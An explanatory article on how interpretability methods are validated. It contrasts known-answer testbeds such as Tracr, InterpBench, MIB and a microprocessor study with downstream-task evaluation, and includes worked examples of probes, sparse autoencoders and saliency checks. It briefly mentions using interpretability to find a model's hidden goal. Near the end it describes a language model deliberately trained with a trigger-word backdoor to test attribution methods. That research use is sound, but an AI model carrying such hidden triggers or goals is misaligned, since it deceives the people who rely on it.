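# Ground-truth validation versus downstream-task evaluation of interpretability methods

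## What does it mean to validate an interpretability method?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. People choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody can read an explanation directly from those numbers. An interpretability method takes a trained model and produces a claim about how it works inside, such as that an image classifier relies on a bird's beak, or that a language model tracks the tone of a film review along one line in its internal space.

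Claims like these can look reasonable and still be wrong. Validating a method means finding out how far to trust its claims, and researchers do this in two main ways. They can apply the method to a system whose workings they already know and see whether it recovers them. They can also use it for a practical task, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and see whether it does better than simpler methods. From about 2023 to 2025, researchers argued over which of these checks should guide research and publication.

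*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. The debate between ground-truth validation and downstream-task evaluation is about the third step. The paper's definition of understanding a network is compatible with both approaches, since it counts knowledge of the network's mechanisms as understanding if people can use it to predict behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

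### The main tools, on one example

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is manageable. Its lists have 768 entries, so one can picture each list as a point in 768-dimensional space.

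A feature is a property that a model represents internally. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. The further a token's activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction. They generated short film reviews from a template, half with words like "incredible" and "enjoyed" and half with words like "horrible" and "hated", and recorded the activations at the adjective. They used five methods to find the direction, the simplest of which subtracts the average activations over the negative reviews from the average over the positive ones. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five methods gave directions with cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, where 100% means the same direction. A random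 direction had a cosine similarity under 3% with any of them.

One of the five recipes was a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. This probe was a logistic regression, which learns a list of weights *w* and turns activations *a* into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−*w*·*a*)), that the review is positive. The weights define a direction, so training the probe also yields a candidate for the feature. When GPT-4 labelled the words at the two extremes of that direction as positive or negative, its labels agreed with the direction 89% of the time.

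Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Tigges and colleagues gave the model the start of a glowing review and subtracted larger and larger multiples of the sentiment direction as it wrote. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent.

Ablation removes or replaces a component's signal to see what changes. For a direction *u* of length one, the simplest version replaces the activations *a* with *a* − (*u*·*a*)*u*, which removes the part of *a* along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. The team tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 hand-labelled one-sentence reviews. Without the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating the direction only at commas, which suggests that the model summarizes a clause's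 tone at the punctuation mark that ends it.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. For the template reviews in GPT-2 small, the proposed circuit consists of nine attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb onto the word "movie". Others collect it from all three words and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its next word.

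A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, as they did with sentiment above. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAEs are meant to separate these things by using more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active at a time.

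Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard recipe. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list *z* = σ(*W*ᵢₙ*h* + *b*ᵢₙ), where σ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then builds a reconstruction *ĥ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z*, in which each column of *W*ₒᵤₜ is one direction and the entries of *z* set how much of each direction to add. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

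L = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is larger when the reconstruction is worse. The sparsity penalty λ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *z*, weighted by λ. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the count, and training works by tiny changes. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making *z* any sparser.

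Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent matches one feature. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small might then contain a latent for enthusiastic reviews without anyone having specified that feature. But no term in the formula depends on how the model later uses its activations, so a latent can make reconstruction more efficient and still correspond to nothing the model uses. Reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, and its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

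### Why a convincing explanation may be false

The best-known warning comes from image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for the network's classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation modifies this calculation by setting negative values to zero at certain points on the way back through the network, which produces crisper and more attractive maps.

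Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several such methods by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and redrawing the map at every stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and the related Guided GradCAM stayed practically the same, still showing the outline of a bird when all the weights were random.

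Other methods gave a mixed result that is in a way more worrying. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the image, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. Yet the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with positive and negative values kept distinct, dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

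Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but only chance level on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. They then compared the failing methods to an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without using a trained network, and its output closely resembles some saliency maps. People had been judging saliency maps by whether they matched the object in the photograph, but that is no evidence about the network.

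The verdict on particular methods is less secure than the general lesson. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image contains a single centred object, the correct map highlights that object, and a map from a random network may highlight it too. Similar maps would then reflect the choice of images rather than a fault in the method. So they built tasks in which the right answer depends on only one of several objects in the image. In one task, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name whichever came from a particular group of categories. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained ones. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes the check on these tasks. The evidence consists largely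 of example maps for the reader to inspect, which is a little awkward given the field's history of judging maps by eye. Still, Yona and Greenfeld knew which map was correct, because they had designed the task so that high accuracy required attending to one object and ignoring the other.

The same problem occurs in language models. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, a widely studied language model, entirely random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations predicted the sentences' sentiment better than chance, and several of the main axes of variation in the activations had a statistically significant correlation with sentiment. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant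 brain activity using the standard analysis.) A random network's activations still carry some information about the input words, which can be enough for a probe to distinguish "awful" from "wonderful". A successful probe therefore shows that information about sentiment is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The ablation result from Tigges and colleagues is stronger evidence than their probe because deleting the direction damaged the model's performance, which would not happen if the direction were a by-product that the model didn't use. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely running every method on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly different result, though they call this a very low bar.

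### The missing answer key

Passing a validation test settles little about an interpretability method, for reasons Jessica Rumbelow explains in the post *The Ground Truth Problem*. In one sense, a network's architecture and weights are already a complete and correct account of it, but that account is useless to a human reader. The description "This model classifies cats" is readable but gives almost no information. Interpretability methods aim for an explanation somewhere in between, where nobody has a correct answer to check their output against.

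Rumbelow gives an example in which two methods are applied to the same cat classifier. One indicates that the network uses ears and whiskers, the other that it uses eyes and tails. Both accounts are easy to understand, and both methods have passed their sanity checks. But sanity checks can only rule out obviously bad methods, so they don't establish which account is more faithful, meaning closer to what the model actually computes. People often ask which answer seems more sensible, but Rumbelow thinks this is a terrible idea, for reasons the saliency maps illustrate. The network may also use all four cues, with each method finding only two of them.

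The natural reply is to experiment on the network itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Austin" when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method produced a diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". To test this hypothesis, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted from the diagram. An explanation that had merely been imposed on the data would be unlikely to pass this test. The team also acknowledges that its examples are selected, and reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

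Interventions of this kind eliminate many false explanations but may leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation and test each against the field's own criteria. Many explanations passed. Several different circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, a single circuit admitted several interpretations, and several distinct algorithms were causally aligned with the same network. Redundancy can cause this. If a network has two pathways and either is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing just one of them passes the test, whichever one it is.

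The dead-salmon paper puts the difficulty in mathematical terms. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers causal questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone set a given activation to zero. Its error is the average gap between its answers and the true ones:

L(*e*) = E[D(*q*(C), *S*ₑ(*q*))]

Here *q*(C) is the network's true answer to a question *q*, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the explanation's answer, D measures the distance between the two, and E averages over the questions the researcher cares about. The task is "identifiable" if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher has agreed don't matter. If several tie, more data of the same kind cannot separate them, so the researcher needs a richer set of questions or a narrower class of admissible explanations. They argue that the most common interpretability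 tasks are not identifiable. The exhaustive proof covers only tiny networks, but large ones seem unlikely to be easier because they have more components and more redundancy.

The sentiment direction shows a mild version of the problem in ordinary research. Tigges and colleagues regard their five directions as noisy approximations of a single true one, and the high similarities between them support that. But they also tested the directions in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, by swapping the value along each direction between a positive and a negative review. The direction trained explicitly to affect the output flipped the model's verdict on 53.5% of the Treebank pairs, while the probe's direction flipped 16.8%. The probe's direction may be a noisier approximation of the true one, or the stronger direction may owe some of its effect to other mechanisms that its training happened to pick up. The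 true sentiment direction isn't known, so neither direction can be checked against it.

Rumbelow suggests testing methods on cases where the correct answer is known. Her simplest case replaces the model with plain addition, so that the output is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Each input then contributes exactly its own value, so a saliency method that works by querying the model should return the input unchanged. Any difference is an error, and one can see which inputs it affects.

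### Two standards

The addition example illustrates the first standard, ground-truth validation, which judges a method by how well it recovers the known workings of a testbed. Ground truth is the correct answer about a system's internal workings, known independently of the method being tested. A testbed is a system that researchers build or choose because they have its ground truth. Examples include a sum, a small network whose algorithm someone has fully worked out, and a microprocessor, which neuroscientists once used to try out their own tools. Ground-truth validation can show whether a method's claims about the testbed are true, but not whether its claims about other systems are. Anyone who then relies on the method for an ordinary model is assuming that it will work as well there.

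The other standard, downstream-task evaluation, judges a method by whether it beats baselines (simpler or competing techniques) on a practical task. The task's goal must be one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Stopping a model from insulting customers qualifies, but finding the circuit behind the insults does not, because only an interpretability method could attempt it. Many baselines, such as telling the model to be polite, are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, such as probes and SAEs, also use its internals. Downstream-task evaluation tests whether having a claim about the model helps with the task. This requires no answer key, so researchers can run the test on the models they actually worry about. Its supporters add that an illusory finding should fail to help once someone tries to use it.

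An older scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), instead separates evaluation within a real application from evaluation without one. The second category relies on people doing simplified tasks or on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity. It is much broader than ground-truth validation, because a low sparsity penalty does not show whether an explanation is true.

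The two questions can have different answers for the same network. Suppose engineers build a network that labels film reviews by adding up the positive words, subtracting the negative ones, and reporting the sign of the total. It makes mistakes on sarcastic reviews, which are full of praise the writer doesn't mean. The practical task is to flag the reviews the network has probably mislabeled, and the baseline flags those with a total close to zero.

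One method yields the claim that the network counts positive and negative words. The claim is true and would score perfectly on a testbed. It adds nothing for this task, because word counts cannot distinguish sarcasm from sincerity, and the obvious way to use the claim, flagging close totals, is already the baseline. The same gap between truth and usefulness appears with real models. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers who have identified a mechanism and confirmed it by intervention still cannot count on being able to control the behaviour it produces.

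Another method identifies a direction in the network's activations as representing sarcasm, but the direction actually tracks the length of the review. Sarcastic reviews in this collection happen to be long, so flagging reviews that score high on the direction catches more mistakes than flagging close totals, and the method does better on the task. The engineers would know the claim was wrong because they never built anything that detects sarcasm. Someone who had only the task score would have no reason to doubt the claim until short sarcastic reviews appeared.

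## How is a method tested on a system whose workings are already known?

### A chip with a complete answer key

Neuroscientists also study systems that nobody can yet explain correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far their field's standard analyses can be trusted by applying them to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and the Atari games console. Because people designed this chip, its workings are documented at every level. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours. In the simulation they could record every transistor and damage any of them, which no experiment on a brain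 allows.

They forced the transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of the circuits that add numbers, and none is specialised for a game. But a neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that some are specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong.

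The other analyses also returned results that look like published neuroscience:

- An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, including some that store the chip's state and some that mostly invert a signal. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor.
- A few transistors switched on most often at particular brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. The five that Jonas and Kording plotted have no direct role in setting brightness.
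- Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated while the chip as a whole was strongly coordinated, a pattern familiar from recordings of neurons.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves. These are by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which infers influence from whether one region's past helps predict another's future, correctly linked the registers (small memory stores) to the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
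- A summary of all the activity in six components picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing.

An engineering student would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has its arithmetic unit act on the registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the analyses produced anything like this explanation, though few of their results were false as descriptions of the data. Donkey Kong does fail without certain transistors, for example. But it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's function from what breaks without it, and that mistake is easy to make when the design isn't available for comparison.

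The experiment's design accounts for some of the poor results. Jonas and Kording concede that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. They also accept that a brain is not a processor, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, free of noise and built from one kind of part. They therefore propose that neuroscientists develop methods that can explain how a processor works, as a step towards using them on brains.

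In the study, two people who know how processors work judged the methods. Their judgment is enough to show that the methods fell well short, but it could not rank two methods that came closer. To rank such methods, researchers need a correct answer to score them against, such as a known circuit.

### Writing the weights from a program

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention heads with blocks called MLPs, which transform each token's activations separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a transformer's weights from a human-written program instead of training them. The program is in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

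One of their examples reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph. The letters feed a variable called is_x, which is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and is_x feeds the output.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the length of the string are.
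3. It translates each operation into a component. Computing is_x involves one letter at a time, so an MLP does it. Averaging is_x over several positions requires moving information, so an attention head does that.
4. It assigns the components to layers so that each one runs after those it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the activations for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

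The resulting network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. The network has four layers, but the first and last do nothing and exist only because the architecture has to alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The complete circuit is therefore known to be one MLP followed by one attention head, and a method that includes either idle layer has made an error.

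Trained networks are never this tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by training a matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. The program had stored each number's destination as one of several separate slots, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity, so the program no longer described exactly how the network sorted. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation.

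### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, consider Tracr's networks too unnatural for testing methods. Most of the weights and activations are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to represent many features in shared dimensions. Compressing the activations doesn't help enough, because components that were entirely zero stay in the network. Tuning a circuit-finding method on such networks would fit it to conditions that never occur in practice.

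One solution is to keep the Tracr circuit as a specification and train a new, larger network to implement it. The training relies on interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. An interchange intervention runs the network on *b* but gives one component the activations it would have had on *s*. The resulting output is written Int(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) for network *M* and component *V*.

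Before training, the researchers match each attention head in the Tracr network *H* to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network *N*, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads are left without a counterpart. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

- **Interchange loss:** Loss(Int(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))). The same swap, made at *V* in the Tracr network and at its counterpart Π(*V*) in the new one, should give the same output.
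- **Strictness loss:** Loss(*y*, Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*)), where *y* is the correct answer for *b*. Swapping a component *U* that has no counterpart should leave the answer unchanged.
- **Behaviour loss:** Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*)). With no swap at all, the network should simply be right.

An earlier technique, interchange intervention training, lacks the strictness loss. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of its three components. Suppose that component computes 3*x* + 2, while one of the spare components adds *x* and the other subtracts it. Replacing the first component's value on input *b* with its value on input *s* gives 3*s* + 2 + *b* − *b*, which matches the specification, so the interchange loss is zero. But the spare components are active, and a method that correctly reported them would contradict the answer key. The strictness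 loss penalises this network because swapping only the component that adds *x* changes the output from 3*b* + 2 to 2*b* + *s* + 2.

Gupta and colleagues continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on held-out data. They then intervened on the components one by one. In networks trained without the strictness loss, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. In networks trained with it, those components had little effect, whether the researchers swapped their activations or replaced them with an average.

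Some components outside the circuit did matter when their activations were set to zero. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers distrust zeroing, but they acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct. A component outside the circuit can add the same constant to every output without incurring any strictness loss, and zeroing removes that constant. So the answer key is best read as a list of the components that make the network respond differently to different inputs.

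The benchmark contains 86 small networks, 85 of which follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

### Scoring a recovered circuit

Suppose the true circuit has 10 edges (connections between components) and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct. Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, 8/12 or 67%. Recall is the share of true edges that the method found, 8/10 or 80%. Neither is enough by itself, since a method could get perfect recall by returning the whole network, or perfect precision by returning a single correct edge.

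Most circuit-discovery methods give every edge a score, and the researcher chooses a threshold above which an edge counts as part of the circuit. The 12 edges are the result of one choice. If the network has 100 edges altogether, 90 of them outside the circuit, other thresholds might give the following:

| Threshold | Edges returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
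| Strict | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0/90 = 0% |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 4/90 = 4.4% |
| Loose | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 15/90 = 16.7% |

The false-positive rate is the share of the 90 wrong edges that the method returned. Plotting recall against this rate for every threshold gives a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. The area under the curve, called AUROC, summarises the method in one number. Joining the three points above to the corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

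A high AUROC can make a method look better than it is. At the loose threshold in the example, more than half of the returned edges are wrong, but they are a small share of the 90 edges outside the circuit. This is typical because circuits usually make up a small part of a network.

### Which methods recover the circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC on 16 of their networks. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) intervenes on edges and discards those that make too little difference to the output. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates every edge's effect from gradients. A variant improves the estimate with integrated gradients, which the researchers computed over several steps between two inputs. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible without spoiling its answers. The researchers tested two versions, one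 that masks components and one that masks edges.

ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing on edges was a close third. Subnetwork probing on components did clearly worse, and plain attribution patching did poorly.

Earlier work could not establish whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better, partly because it scored them against circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. When the correct circuits were known, ACDC beat the component version of subnetwork probing with a p-value of about 0.0004. The effect size was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen ACDC score would exceed a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time.

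The poor result for plain attribution patching is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap came out right. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so its poor result may be due to how the testbed was built. This possibility also weakens their suggestion that the benchmark is a worst case, so that methods that fail on it will also fail on large models. However, the integrated gradients method also relies on gradients, and it did well.

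### Adding models without an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, combines a testbed of this kind with ordinary language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained one network to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification and scored methods on it by AUROC. They also tested the methods on GPT-2 small and three newer models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in those four models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness instead:

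*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* measures how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the answer for an altered version of the input. To compute *m*(circuit), the researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered input. For *m*(nothing), they replace every activation in the network this way. A circuit that behaves like the full model has *f* = 1.

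Larger circuits can match the model more easily, so Mueller and colleagues compute *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve of *f* against size and the line *f* = 1. It is 0 for a method whose circuits match the model at every size. The area under the curve is called the circuit performance ratio. This ratio can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components working against the correct answer may favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. The ratio therefore rewards finding the components that help, while the distance is the better guide to whether a circuit describes the whole mechanism.

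On average, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on both measures. The table gives some results for indirect object identification. "Inputs" and "activations" are versions of integrated gradients, named for what they vary step by step.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
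| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The two kinds of score don't always agree. Exact edge patching swaps each edge in turn and directly measures the effect, which attribution patching only approximates. It found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it was run on fewer examples, as it is so slow, and because it tests edges one at a time when their effects may depend on one another. Information flow routes, which keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, ties with one version of integrated gradients on the known circuit but finds far less faithful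 circuits in both language models.

The disagreement is a reason not to assume that the most faithful circuit is the true one. However, these are different networks, so a method could actually be better on one than on another. A single known circuit is also weak evidence, as the 0.44 for random scores suggests.

MIB's other track tests whether a method can locate a single variable of an algorithm inside a model. One hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers represents whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If the method has found the right features, copying their values from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

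Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to make these swaps work, generally performed best. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did no better than individual dimensions of the activations. For example, for the variable that records the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question, the average scores on Gemma-2 were 77% for distributed alignment search, 63% for individual dimensions and 51% for SAE latents. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because its training optimised the quantity that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues present it as an upper reference point for methods that learn their features without being told the variable.

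Every method did badly on the carry variable. Results were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly encouraging for Llama-3.1. This would count against the methods if the models were compiled networks, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not have a carry variable.

Later submissions improved on many of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition built around MIB that drew eight methods for finding circuits and two for finding variables. One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and got the highest performance ratio on GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data and dropped edges that helped in some resamples and hurt in others. Its circuits mostly stayed very close to the full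 model, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 their distance from it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a plain baseline. A third team scored whole paths through the network instead of single edges and did well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. They report no scores on the known circuit for any submission, so the progress is in faithfulness, and nobody has shown that the new methods recover more of a true circuit.

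The two submissions for finding variables added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama-3.1, the score for locating the variable for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls. The simpler, less flexible submission did about as well as the other, which is somewhat reassuring.

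### Planted cues

Feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score parts of the input instead of parts of the network. Their answer key can be much smaller, since it only has to identify which parts of the input the network uses. Researchers can often control that through the training data.

The difficulty is making sure that the network uses the planted cue. One earlier dataset paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label, on the assumption that a network would rely on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on this dataset could also do well from the animal alone. For their own test, they took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned new labels by coin flip, which made the birds useless for prediction. They then altered every image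 with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using the alteration.

About 70 of the 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and a correct map for these should place nearly all its weight on the altered region. When that region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of the weight there, compared with about 40% for a random map. The methods also tended to miss the cue when the network used its absence to predict a negative label.

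Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. Researchers sometimes treat a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, as a measure of each word's importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, although nothing else could predict the label. This network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so it could have picked up an article from the word beside it, but the weights are still misleading about which input words matter.

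A single cue is also a fairly easy test. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated simple images containing a letter and two boxes, and trained networks to follow rules of varying complexity. When the rule depended on one object, most of the ten saliency methods they tried did reasonably well on average. When it depended on several, such as "answer yes only if both boxes are present", none reached the overlap score of 0.5 with the right region that the study required for a correct map.

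Tests like these can also catch mistakes in software. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and ran common attribution methods on them. In one network, certain inputs could not affect the prediction, so the method DeepLIFT should have had an error of zero. The version in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9. Captum was applying a correction at the wrong point in the calculation, and the error disappeared once Lee and colleagues moved that correction.

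They also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Removing words and observing the output identified the trigger perfectly, with a score of 1.00, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. On a second version of the model, trained to respond less reliably, word removal scored only 0.08. The methods kept the same ranking, but the low scores could mean either that the methods work poorly on a less artificial model or that the trigger is no longer the whole correct answer, since a model that doesn't always respond to the trigger must also be responding to other words.

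## Does success on a known system carry over to a real model?

Researchers test methods on systems they understand because they hope to use them on systems they don't. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The method recovers the correct answer in the testbed.
2. The testbed resembles real models in the ways that matter to the method.
3. So people can trust what the method tells them about real models.

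Measures such as AUROC address the first premise. The second is harder to check because nobody has the correct answers for the real models that the testbed should resemble.

### How realistic are the testbeds?

Gupta and colleagues checked the resemblance in two ways. They first compared the weights in one layer of networks that all perform the letter-counting task. The InterpBench network's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network, but the Tracr network's weights did not. They then ran ACDC on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks, replaced every component it rejected with average activations, and measured the accuracy of the remainder at different thresholds. The InterpBench networks' accuracy followed the pattern of the ordinary networks more closely than the Tracr networks' accuracy did.

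The ACDC comparison is more relevant because it concerns how the networks respond to an interpretability method. But the ordinary networks were also small, and each had learned a single task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent the larger models people care about.

They also left sparse autoencoders out of their tests. A network that performs one task has few features for a sparse autoencoder to separate. A testbed can therefore be useless for evaluating one method even if it is a fair test of another.

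A testbed network trained in a realistic way may not learn the algorithm its designers expected. They can force it to learn a particular algorithm, but then the forcing, or the algorithm itself, may be unrealistic. InterpBench forces the algorithm, using penalties that ordinary training doesn't include.

Without a testbed, researchers have to think of everything that might have fooled their method. A testbed arguably improves on this by reducing most of those doubts to whether the testbed is realistic enough, which researchers can work on. Gupta and colleagues suggest building networks that each implement many circuits, and controlling directions within a component instead of whole attention heads.

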